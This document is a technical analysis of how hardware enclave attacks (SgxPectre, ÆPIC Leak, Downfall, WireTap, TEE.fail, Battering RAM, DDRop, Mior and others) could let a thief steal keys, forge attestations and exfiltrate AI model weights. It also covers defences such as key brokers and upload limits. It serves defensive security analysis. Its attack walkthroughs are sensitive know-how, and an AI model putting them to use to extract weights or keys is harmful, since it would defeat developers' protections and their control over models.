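| SgxPectre: sealing and attestation keys | 6.6 seconds per byte on average | Required | Suitable instructions in the enclave's libraries | Microcode; attestation warns of unpatched processors |
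| CacheOut: sealing key of a test enclave | 1.5 minutes, plus 5 seconds of searching | Required | TSX and hyperthreading on | Microcode due June 2020 |
| SGAxe: Intel's sealing key and the attestation key | 84% of bytes correct; correction took seconds | Required | TSX and hyperthreading on | As above, with old attestation keys invalidated |
| ÆPIC Leak: AES key | 1.35 seconds, 94% | Required | Older interrupt-controller mode | Working on a fix at publication |
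| ÆPIC Leak: 1,024-bit RSA key | 81.81 seconds, 72% | Required | As above | As above |
| Downfall: sealing key | 40 seconds, with some reruns | Required | None beyond a vulnerable processor | Microcode announced for August 2023 |
| Downfall: OpenSSL key in another virtual machine | 10 seconds; 100% for 16-byte keys, 86% for 32-byte keys | Not required | Hyperthreading on | As above |

An attacker who controls the operating system can change the settings, so they were rarely much of an obstacle. An ordinary cloud customer lacks that control and could have used only Foreshadow or Downfall's attack on another virtual machine.

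### New keys after each leak

A stolen key can still be used after the processor is fixed, so Intel also has to replace the keys, a process it calls Trusted Computing Base Recovery. After Foreshadow, for example, Intel released microcode that changed SGX's security version number. The processor uses this number when it computes a sealing key, so it produces different keys after the update. Someone who stole a key earlier can't use it to open files that an enclave seals under the new version.

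Chen and colleagues explain that a patched processor can still compute its older sealing keys, because enclaves need them to open old files, but an unpatched processor can't compute the newer ones. If it could, an attacker could reinstall the old microcode and steal the new keys. The stolen key still opens anything the enclave sealed under the old version, including copies the attacker made before the update.

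According to Intel, the parties that rely on attestation also have to act, by comparing a machine's signed report with what they expect and deciding whether to trust it. After SgxPectre, Intel's server marked signatures from unpatched processors as out of date, but Intel let each enclave's developer decide whether to accept them. Chen and colleagues thought this too lenient, because an attacker with a stolen key could produce such a signature without an enclave. They urged developers to reject unpatched machines.

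After SGAxe, Intel said it would invalidate all attestation keys it had previously signed (The Hacker News, 2020). Until then, the usual check did not reveal the leak, because the machine that leaked its key was fully updated and trusted.

Van Schaik and colleagues told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, about eight months before the planned fix. In that time, an attacker gaining 3 new bytes per second, as in CacheOut's picture test, would have copied about 63 megabytes of a model. The same attacker would have taken a sealing key in minutes.

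The attestation keys in these attacks belonged to the retired EPID scheme, but the current scheme also seals its attestation key, so a new leak of the same kind could expose it in the same way. (Researchers have also taken attestation keys with devices that watch the traffic between processor and memory.)

Replacing keys would be harder if someone extracted the root keys that Intel builds into each processor. The researcher Ermolov has said he did this on some older processors, where a microcode flaw left the root keys for sealing and attestation in place when the processor should have cleared them. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* argues that his findings cause no practical damage and that the impact is small because Intel no longer supports those processors.

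## What would a stolen key open in a system that serves a model?

A stolen key could decrypt a whole model within minutes, but only if the thief also has a copy of the encrypted weight file. A data-encryption key decrypts that file directly. A sealing key decrypts only what one enclave stored on one processor. An attestation key lets a thief pose as a genuine enclave and request the data-encryption key from the key broker, the service that releases it.

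### From the encrypted file to the graphics processor

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a reference design for running a model on machines that its developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's servers or a customer's own. It is a set of principles rather than a description of a particular service.

The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in storage, which can be less secure than the TEE because the file is useless without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control this storage and everything else outside the TEE. The design should therefore protect the weights even if the attacker already has the encrypted file.

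A program called the loader runs inside the TEE. Its code contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. To get the weights, the loader creates a short-lived public-private key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document that includes the public key, and the loader sends this document to the key broker. If the document passes the broker's checks, the broker encrypts the data-encryption key with the public key and sends the result back. Only the enclave should have the private key, so only it should be able to decrypt the reply.

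In a common variant, the broker also holds a master key that never leaves it. The loader sends the encrypted data-encryption key to the broker, which decrypts it with the master key. A leak from the enclave would then expose the data-encryption key but not the master key.

The weights must then reach the graphics processor (GPU), and how they get there determines what a leak on the main processor (CPU) could reveal.

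| Route to the GPU | Readable weights on the CPU | Keys on the CPU |
|---|---|---|
| The broker releases the key only to a TEE inside the GPU | Never | None that opens the weights |
| A TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for a TEE inside the GPU | During loading | Data-encryption key, short-lived private key, key for the encrypted link to the GPU |
| A TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and sends them to a GPU that has no TEE of its own | During loading, and unencrypted on the link as well | Data-encryption key, short-lived private key |

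If the broker releases the key only to the GPU, the CPU only passes along encrypted data, so none of the SGX attacks would reveal the weights or a key to them.

If the CPU decrypts the weights, they pass through it quickly. In the 306 seconds that the vLLM project took to load a 1.45-terabyte model, ÆPIC Leak's fastest setting would capture about 540 kilobytes, or one byte in 2.7 million. The same attack extracted a 16-byte key in 1.35 seconds on average. An attacker who controls the operating system could restart the loader and capture a little more each time, but every restart requires another request to the broker, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to log.

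The key for the encrypted link to the GPU may be as valuable to an attacker as the data-encryption key. The re-encrypted weights pass through a memory buffer that the CPU and GPU share, and an attacker who controls the operating system could probably record everything in it. With the link's key, they could decrypt the recording without needing the stored weight file.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, a leak on the CPU can't expose them. The design doesn't protect copies outside the system. The weights are normally unencrypted when training ends, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup could defeat the whole design.

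### A sealing key opens one enclave's files

The loader needs no sealing key if it fetches the data-encryption key from the broker at every start. A developer might still have the loader store a sealed copy of that key on the server's disk, so that the server can restart while the broker is offline. Someone who stole the sealing key could then decrypt that copy to get the data-encryption key.

The Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, used sealing for a similar reason: it saved the network's validating computers from having to attest again after every restart. Each computer kept a sealed copy of the same 32-byte secret, from which the network derived the keys to all its transactions. In 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues broke this protection in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail. They joined the network with their own server, used ÆPIC Leak to extract the sealing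 key, and decrypted the 4-kilobyte file that held the secret.

The sealing key worked only for that enclave on that server. But the secret it protected was the same on every server and had never changed, so van Schaik and colleagues could have read every private transaction in the network's history, though they decrypted only their own. A developer that gave every server the same data-encryption key, and let the servers seal it, would run the same risk, because an attacker with one server's sealing key could recover the key for every copy of the weight file.

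A sealing key is worth little if the enclave has sealed nothing important, and worth more if the developer seals files under its company-wide identity. CyberLink did this with its film player, PowerDVD, so any CyberLink enclave on the same computer could open the player's sealed keys.

### A data-encryption key opens the weight file

The data-encryption key works on any computer, without an enclave or a broker. A broker can normally refuse a request to decrypt, but it loses that control once it has given the key to an enclave that leaks.

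The thief still needs the encrypted file. Whoever operates the servers can get it, because it has to pass through their storage to reach the TEE. An outsider who took the key from a neighbouring virtual machine may have no access to the file, and the key is useless without it.

If the thief can read the file, the whole theft takes roughly

T = t + 8S / B

where t is the time needed to steal the key, S is the size of the file in bytes, and B is the speed of the network in bits per second. For 1 terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, the copying takes 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Stealing the key adds little. Even the three minutes that CacheOut would need for a 32-byte key bring the total only to about 16 minutes, compared with 95 years for leaking the same terabyte directly at ÆPIC Leak's careful setting.

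| Network speed | 1 TB | 1.56 TB | 8 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 35 hours | 7.4 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |

These times assume that the thief has the full capacity of the link and that the storage can keep up. Decryption should add little time, because processors have built-in instructions for AES and the thief can decrypt one part of the file while the next arrives. A larger model still takes longer to steal, but a 10-gigabit link is about 700,000 times faster than the fastest measured leak from an enclave. The speed of the side channel has almost no effect on the total time. The theft depends on whether the thief can read the file and how much data they can send out.

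The thief can also copy the encrypted weights first and keep them until a new flaw exposes the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later." Encrypting the weights again under a new key would not protect a copy already taken. The Secret Network had the same problem. It could move to a new secret, but it could not make its past transactions private again.

A developer can use a different key at each site so that a stolen key opens only the copies at that site. But every copy contains the whole model, so a thief needs only one key and the matching file to get it.

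### A forged attestation gets the key from the broker

A thief can use a stolen attestation key to request the data-encryption key, which decrypts the weights. The thief signs a document stating that the developer's loader is running inside a genuine TEE, and puts their own public key in it. If the broker accepts the document, it encrypts the data-encryption key with the thief's public key, and the thief decrypts the reply on an ordinary computer.

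A thief could get the attestation key from a machine that doesn't run the model, for example by buying a vulnerable computer and extracting its key at leisure. The thief could then use the key to impersonate one of the developer's servers. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, pointed out in 2025 that authentication based on attestation alone fails if even one machine's key, anywhere in the world, has leaked and not been revoked.

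Intel's confidential virtual machines have the same weakness, because a Quoting Enclave signs their attestations too. A leak from SGX can therefore matter even if the model never runs in an SGX enclave. *TEE.fail* also forged attestations, using a device on the memory bus, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) forged them on AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone.

A thief can sometimes get the data-encryption key without forging an attestation. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in an old version of the loader but forgets to remove that version from the broker's list. The thief can run the old version in a genuine TEE, obtain a valid attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

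The broker may be easier to attack than any enclave. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules on who may decrypt. The developer can avoid this by running the broker inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, as requiring this for the models that most need protection. But the master key would then also be inside a TEE, where a side channel might leak it.

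### How the Blu-ray keys got out

Van Schaik and colleagues used a forged attestation to obtain the keys that protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play these discs on a PC. It downloaded the decryption keys from CyberLink's server, which acted as the key broker, and handled them inside SGX enclaves.

The researchers extracted the attestation key from a Skylake laptop processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow. They then replaced Intel's Quoting Enclave with a Python script that would sign any identity they chose. They took CyberLink's key-downloading program out of its enclave, ran it as a normal program, and used the script to attest that it was still inside. CyberLink's server accepted the attestation and sent the keys.

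With those keys, a modified version of the free media player VLC played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. The size of the film made no difference to the attack, because the encrypted film was already on the disc.

This is an imperfect precedent for model weights. Anyone can get the encrypted file by buying a Blu-ray disc, whereas developers of closed models do not sell copies of their encrypted weights. CyberLink could revoke a compromised key to protect future discs, while a developer whose weights have leaked can't get them back. But a key broker for weights depends on the same check that failed for Blu-ray, where a remote server accepted a signature without detecting that the signing key had leaked.

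### Why vendors keep trusting unpatched machines

CyberLink's server could have turned the laptop away, but it accepted machines that Intel's attestation service reported as out of date.

Van Schaik and colleagues blame how SGX fixes reach users. SGX does not trust the operating system, so Intel distributes the fixes through updates to the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. Each motherboard manufacturer has to test and release the update for each of its products. The researchers collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and found about 5,300 first fixes, each for one serious SGX flaw on one device. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125.

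Those figures show only when a fix became available. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that many owners never install it, because they have to do so by hand and a BIOS update can damage the motherboard. A vendor that insists on fully patched machines may therefore shut out many of its customers for months, and researchers have sometimes found several new SGX flaws in a year. CyberLink chose to accept machines that weren't fully patched so that it could keep its customers.

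A company that serves a model from data centres has professional staff and far fewer machines to update, so it should be able to patch them sooner. On the day a flaw became public, it would still have to decide whether to trust its unpatched servers or take them out of service.

Even a strict broker, one that accepted only fully trusted machines, would have been exposed to ÆPIC Leak. The flaw became public on 9 August 2022, and two months later Intel's service still reported affected machines as fully trusted. Intel had planned to change this by 7 March 2023, but later moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. For at least 16 weeks, a strict broker would have accepted some machines whose attestation keys an attacker could extract, including the server used to break the Secret Network's privacy.

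### When a forged attestation fails

A broker that admits only machines on a list will reject a forgery made with a key stolen from a machine that isn't on it. Intel's older EPID scheme could prevent a broker from keeping such a list, because it could hide which processor had signed. The current scheme uses ordinary signatures, so a broker can recognise a particular machine's key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related check, in which a machine must prove that it belongs to a trusted organisation. Neither check stops a thief who takes the key from an approved machine, as a dishonest data-centre operator could.

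Revoking the stolen key also works, but someone has to know about the theft first. Sardar notes that a hostile operator has no incentive to report it.

A stolen Intel key can't sign an attestation for a GPU from another manufacturer. If the broker releases the data-encryption key only to a TEE inside the GPU, a thief can't obtain it by forging a CPU attestation. The protection is weaker if the broker releases the key to the CPU and requires the GPU only to attest as well. The thief could then combine a forged CPU report with a genuine one from any real GPU, unless the broker can check that both come from the same machine.

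### Connections that reach the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to misdirect an attested connection without stealing an attestation key or a data-encryption key. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that this problem affected Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

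The weakness is in attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections. An ordinary TLS server presents a certificate that proves its name. In some attested versions, the server presents evidence about its software instead. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that the client can then verify what software it is connected to but not whose machine is running it. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

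A key broker that checks only the software will send the data-encryption key to an attacker's computer if the attacker runs the loader there in a genuine TEE. The attacker can do this because the loader's code is not secret. The key would still be inside an enclave, but the attacker would have chosen the processor, would control the operating system and would have plenty of time to extract the 16 or 32 bytes.

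In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and a genuine server, passes off the server's attestation as their own, and reads the traffic. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the real service still answers every request, so the client sees nothing unusual.

Some designs tie the attestation to the connection only with a random number, which *TEE Anchor* classes as weak. Others include the server's public key, so the attacker needs the matching short-lived private key. *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, covers one such system and lists physical access, transient-execution attacks and side channels as ways to get that key. This attack can therefore also begin with the leak of one small secret.

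Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying attestation to a connection during its setup. Assuming that the short-lived key could leak, they found that none prevented relay attacks. They recommend attesting after the setup instead. One vendor, Privasys, made that change in September 2026. A proposed internet standard for attested TLS had been withdrawn by its authors in July.

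In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the fault lies in one way of joining attestation to a connection, not in the hardware, and that a system can avoid it by checking the attestation before sending secrets. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software and says its product already works this way. The argument fits the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in which the broker encrypts the data-encryption key with the public key from the attestation document. Someone who relays that exchange can't read the reply unless they have also extracted the enclave's short-lived private key. With this design alone, however, the broker can't verify whose machine sent the request.

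## Do physical attacks and newer TEEs remove the speed limit?

Some attacks do remove the speed limit. The rates measured for SGX apply only to attacks that sample leaked data, where the attacker has to recover each byte from many noisy readings. Since 2025, researchers have also published attacks that switch off a TEE's protection or make the processor decrypt memory for the attacker. The attacker can then read that memory with ordinary commands, so copying a model becomes much like copying any other large file.

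If the protection itself fails, the time to copy S bytes is

T = t + S / v

where t is the time needed to break the protection and v is the speed at which the machine can then read out its own memory. The first part, t, is the same for a 16-byte key and an 8-terabyte model.

New sampling attacks are still slow. The Hacker News (2025) gives a rate of 32 bytes per second for VMScape, in which a virtual machine reads data from the software that hosts it. At that rate, reading a terabyte would take about 990 years.

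Several of the attacks that don't depend on sampling use a memory interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic between them. These attacks will still matter after Intel drops SGX, because SGX's successor, TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP share the memory encryption weaknesses that interposers exploit.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Researchers monitored the wires between processor and memory before 2025, but learned less from them. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that memory addresses travel unencrypted, so an observer can record which locations an enclave uses.

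The counters in the first SGX processors made the same data look different each time the processor wrote it. Intel dropped them from its server processors, where the ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) depends on only three things:

C = E(K, a, D)

K is the key, a is the memory address and D is the data. The key stays the same while the machine is running, so the encryption is deterministic, like the AMD encryption that *HyperTheft* attacked. An observer on the wires can recognise a value that has appeared at that address before.

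In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which used this to steal an attestation key from SGX. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer only observed the traffic and cost less than $1,000 to make from second-hand electronics.

The researchers watched the enclave sign an attestation. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number, which the signing program splits into short chunks. For each chunk, the program picks an entry from a table small enough for an attacker to build a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. The attacker can then see which entry the program used for each chunk, even if the code takes the same steps for every number. If the chunks were 4 bits long, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate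 the private key from the signature.

WireTap took less than 45 minutes to get the key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The stolen key let the researchers forge SGX attestations, a danger that the leakage rate doesn't measure. Extracting 32 bytes in 45 minutes is about 0.012 bytes per second, and leaking a terabyte at that rate would take 2.7 million years.

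WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory. A month later, the same group extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use, in *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* reports building it for under $1,000. The device could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 DDR5 channels for SGX and TDX. The researchers therefore changed the operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through that channel.

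They needed to observe only one signing operation. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

The researchers took the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel's software uses to certify attestation keys, from a fully updated and trusted machine. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any SGX enclave or TDX virtual machine. They used fifth-generation Xeon servers, but Intel's notice on *TEE.fail* also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

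The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory bus from reading it.

None of this lets the attacker read model weights directly, because of encryption rather than speed. A memory module carries billions of bytes per second, and weights held in main memory pass the interposer whenever the processor fetches them. But they are encrypted in 16-byte blocks, and a dictionary is practical only if a block has few possible contents. Each block holds sixteen 8-bit weights. Even if each weight had only 16 likely values, there would be about 18 billion billion possible blocks, and the attacker would need a separate dictionary for every address. The encryption therefore protects a small model's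 weights about as well as a large one's.

An attacker can also steal an application's own secret instead of the attestation key. TEE.fail did this to the Secret Network, a private blockchain that some of the same researchers had already broken into with ÆPIC Leak in 2022. The attack extracted one server's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key that all the servers share. This worked without forged attestation, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped it.

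### A GPU attestation borrowed from another computer

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing gives some graphics processors (GPUs) a TEE of their own. *TEE.fail* showed that AI workloads could pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running without any TEE protection.

The researchers used the stolen Intel key to forge the main processor's attestation. For the GPU, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and the software accepted it as coming from their machine. They tested two applications built on dstack, the Phala Network's toolkit for running programs under TDX. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, documents containing runnable code, and the other was a front end for a language model.

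Nothing tied the GPU's attestation to the machine presenting it, so the researchers did not have to break into the GPU or steal a key from NVIDIA. A user of the language model would have believed that the operator couldn't read their prompts.

A key broker that accepted such a pair of attestations would give an unprotected machine the data-encryption key for a developer's weights.

### Old data that still decrypts

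Giving up the counters also removed freshness, the guarantee that lets the processor detect out-of-date ciphertext, and so left server memory open to replay. Battering RAM exploits this weakness. WireTap's researchers called that attack and their own "two sides of the same coin", as quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The interposer behaves normally and passes all the checks while the server starts up. Once the attacker switches it on, it redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, which lets the attacker save encrypted data and put it back later.

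This is particularly damaging for SGX because its enclaves share one memory encryption key. An attacker can save the ciphertext from a victim's page, get the same address assigned to their own enclave and put the ciphertext back. The processor will then decrypt it for the attacker's enclave. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

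Battering RAM has none of ÆPIC Leak's permanent gaps, and it works on the same third-generation Xeon servers. The interposer affects only the memory module it is attached to, so someone copying a whole model would probably have to move the data onto that module in stages or fit an interposer to every module. Interposers cost 50 euros each, so the second option would be fairly cheap.

DDR5 blocked the address trick that Battering RAM relied on. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) got around this by making the memory discard selected writes, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. The interposer's parts cost $159, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

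DDRop's main target was TDX, in which trusted firmware on the processor keeps the page tables that determine what memory each protected virtual machine can reach. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left there beforehand. An attacker who runs their own virtual machine can then direct it to any address in the server's memory, including the records that TDX keeps about other virtual machines.

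One of those records stores whether the virtual machine is in debug mode, which developers use for testing and which lets the host read the machine's memory. The record is encrypted under the victim's key, which the attacker doesn't have, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts to random values. Since the debug setting is a single bit, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning it on. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is more than 99 percent.

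The host then copies the victim's memory as plain text through the debug interface and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also forged an attestation. They started their own virtual machine and replaced the recorded measurement of its software with that of a legitimate program. TDX then signed the false measurement. The attack doesn't require a stolen key, so Intel has none to revoke.

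The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the researchers read a victim's memory and turned on debug mode only in TDX's default mode, called logical integrity. A stronger option, cryptographic integrity, would stop one virtual machine from tampering with another's data. It doesn't stop the forged attestation, because there the attacker tampers only with their own virtual machine.

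### Copying memory through the debug interface

DDRop makes bulk reading possible, but the researchers' website gives no speed for it. The interposer is needed only until debug mode is on. After that, the speed depends on how quickly the host can make debug requests.

To copy a terabyte in 30 days, the host would have to read about 386,000 bytes, or 94 pages of 4 kilobytes, per second, which is slow for a computer. If each request took a microsecond and returned only 8 bytes, a single core would read 8 million bytes per second and copy the terabyte in about 35 hours. These numbers are illustrative, but even an interface a hundred times slower would copy the terabyte in under five months.

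The attacker also would not have billions of wrong bytes to correct, because the debug interface returns the stored data itself.

If the model runs on a GPU, the weights may be in the virtual machine's memory only during loading. The attacker could copy them then, or look for the keys that protect them. An attacker who can also write to that memory might be able to change the virtual machine's program so that it fetches the weights back from the GPU. This hasn't been part of any published demonstration, but the GPU might allow the request because the program needs GPU access to run the model.

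### AMD's protection, broken from software

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published three attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that gain access to a virtual machine's memory without adding an interposer or other device to the memory bus. All three corrupt the Reverse Map Table, where the processor records who owns each page of memory and what the owner may do with it. They do this while SEV-SNP is starting up, before the table is protected.

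The first, *RMPocalypse*, used a single write at the right moment to disable the table's checks. The researchers could then turn on debug mode, bypass attestation and extract all of a virtual machine's secrets, and the attack worked every time. *Fabricked*, published in 2026, rerouted data inside the processor. Tom's Hardware reports that it also succeeded in every attempt and needed no physical access or code inside the victim's virtual machine.

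Mior, the most recent of the three, also changes the routing but exploits a separate flaw. AMD's security processor fills in the table at start-up, and XCA, the group behind the attack, redirected those writes to a graphics card it controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers chose a graphics card because it could return the values it had received, and they believe the security processor reads those values back to check them. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was never filled in.

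The researchers then turned on debugging for a virtual machine configured to disallow it, and used the security processor's commands to read and write its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding enabled. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. A company that runs AI servers normally has all of these.

The evidence for Mior comes from one Zen 5 processor. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but they couldn't test this because they had no machine whose BIOS they could change.

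Unlike Mior, Skyfall relies on sampling, though it attacks the same AMD technology. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved data remains in the fastest cache. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor predicts where in this cache to look from a short hash of the address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the attacker picks one whose hash matches the victim's and briefly receives the victim's data.

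With Skyfall, the researchers recovered the contents of registers and a disk-encryption key. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in its registers, though they say a real attacker could step through the program to reach that point. The number of bytes leaked per second still limits this kind of attack, so copying a large model directly would be slow, but the key is short enough to steal.

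### What the size of the weights still protects

The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker gets. Its last column covers direct copying of the weights, because a stolen decryption key decrypts a model of any size.

| Attack | What the attacker gets | Platform shown | What it takes | Does size protect the weights from direct copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Register contents and a disk key | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Yes |
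| TEE.fail on AMD | Signing keys from a virtual machine | SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Interposer under $1,000 | No, but the encryption does |
| WireTap | Attestation key, so forged attestations | SGX, DDR4 | Interposer under $1,000, under 45 minutes | No, but the encryption does |
| TEE.fail on Intel | Key that approves attestation keys, so forged attestations | SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Interposer under $1,000, one signature | No, but the encryption does |
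| DDRop, cryptographic integrity | Forged attestation | TDX, DDR5 | $159 interposer | Direct copying not shown |
| DDRop, default mode | Open reading of memory and forged attestation | TDX, DDR5 | $159 interposer | No |
| Battering RAM | Open reading and writing of memory | SGX, DDR4 | Interposer under 50 euros | No |
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Mior | Open reading of memory and forged attestation | SEV-SNP | Software; Mior also uses a device such as a graphics card | No |

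A forged attestation also removes the advantage of size if the broker accepts it and the thief has the encrypted weight file.

An attacker who can read memory in plaintext does not need the file or the broker. A larger model then takes longer to copy only because there is more data to read and send elsewhere, and an operator who owns the server can save the copy to a local disk instead.

### When the attacker owns the building

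Intel and AMD both say that their TEEs are not meant to stop physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave this as its reason for not planning a fix for TEE.fail. Intel says that its memory encryption does not protect against interposer attacks and that TEE.fail did not change its position.

Keysight (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always left out physical attacks. Bringing them into scope would require new hardware. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode can't update the encryption engine in current processors, and SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

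For a developer who rents servers from a large cloud company, the exclusion may be acceptable. The most likely attacker is someone who has broken in over the internet, perhaps by taking over an administrator's account, and can't attach anything to a memory module. The cloud company also has guards and locked racks, and its reputation depends on them.

The vendors' position is much weaker when the developer distrusts the operator. Intel (2025) describes TDX as protecting a virtual machine "from the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator", but an administrator may well have physical access to the server. If a customer runs the developer's model on its own premises, the customer can open the server whenever it likes. The developer uses a TEE because it doesn't want to trust the customer, yet the vendors leave the machine's physical security to that customer.

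De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one brief period of physical access to install the interposer. The rest of the attack runs in software. Their examples of how an attacker could get this access include data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, and government compulsion. The last two could affect even an honest operator.

Guards at the developer's chosen data centre don't help if a thief forges the attestation with a key taken from the thief's own server. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, makes the related point that users have no way of knowing where the hardware is (reported in Wombatech, 2025). An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of processor, but not who has physical access to the hardware.

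Some companies answer that they never relied on the hardware to stop physical attacks. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, a TDX-based system for assembling Ethereum transactions, objected that the TEE.fail team had attacked a lab copy that lacked the production system's security arrangements. It also said that physical attacks were already part of its threat model and required no changes. The objection is fair against claims that someone has broken into BuilderNet itself. But Flashbots' response also implies that BuilderNet depends on something besides the TEE to keep out an operator with an interposer, and a model developer would need similar protection.

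The exclusion does not cover attacks like Mior, because AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted. AMD lists firmware fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 2026, with updates for server makers planned for November and December. Each operator then has to install the updates, and an operator who wants to read the weights has a reason not to install them.

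## Which defences does the size of the weights support?

Because the weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how much data leaves a data centre, or how much a thief can hide in that data. Such limits can make a theft take months or years instead of hours. They can't prevent the theft of a 32-byte encryption key, so a developer also has to protect its keys and keep the encrypted weight file away from thieves.

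### Limiting what leaves the data centre

A model's users mostly receive text, which takes up far less space than the weights. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this difference as a defence by capping the total data that leaves a developer's inference servers, the machines that run the model for users. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who fully controls those servers can't get the weights out while they are still worth having.

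At a limit of U bytes per day, stealing S bytes takes at least S / U days:

| Daily limit | 1 TB | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 8 TB (estimate for Mythos 5) | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.6 days | 8 days | 3 microseconds |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 156 days | 2.2 years | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 1 GB | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 22 years | 3 milliseconds |

The developer can't set the limit below what its users need. Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company generates about 100 billion words per day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes of plain text. A limit high enough for all of it would also allow a terabyte of weights to leave in less than two days.

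Greenblatt therefore proposed compressing the replies. Copies of a weaker model, which the developer could accept losing, run inside and outside the protected data centre and predict the strong model's next token. The servers then send only the information needed to correct those predictions. When Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models, the corrections took less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits, but thought this would need further measures, such as training the strong model to be more predictable.

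Greenblatt's example assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would be 100 terabytes. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, that output would total 10 terabytes, so even a thief who took over all of it would get only a tenth of the model. At 1 bit per token, it would total 100 terabytes, enough for a full copy. If the model were 8 terabytes instead, even 0.1 bits per token would be enough.

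Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits would cheaply force thieves to breach the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

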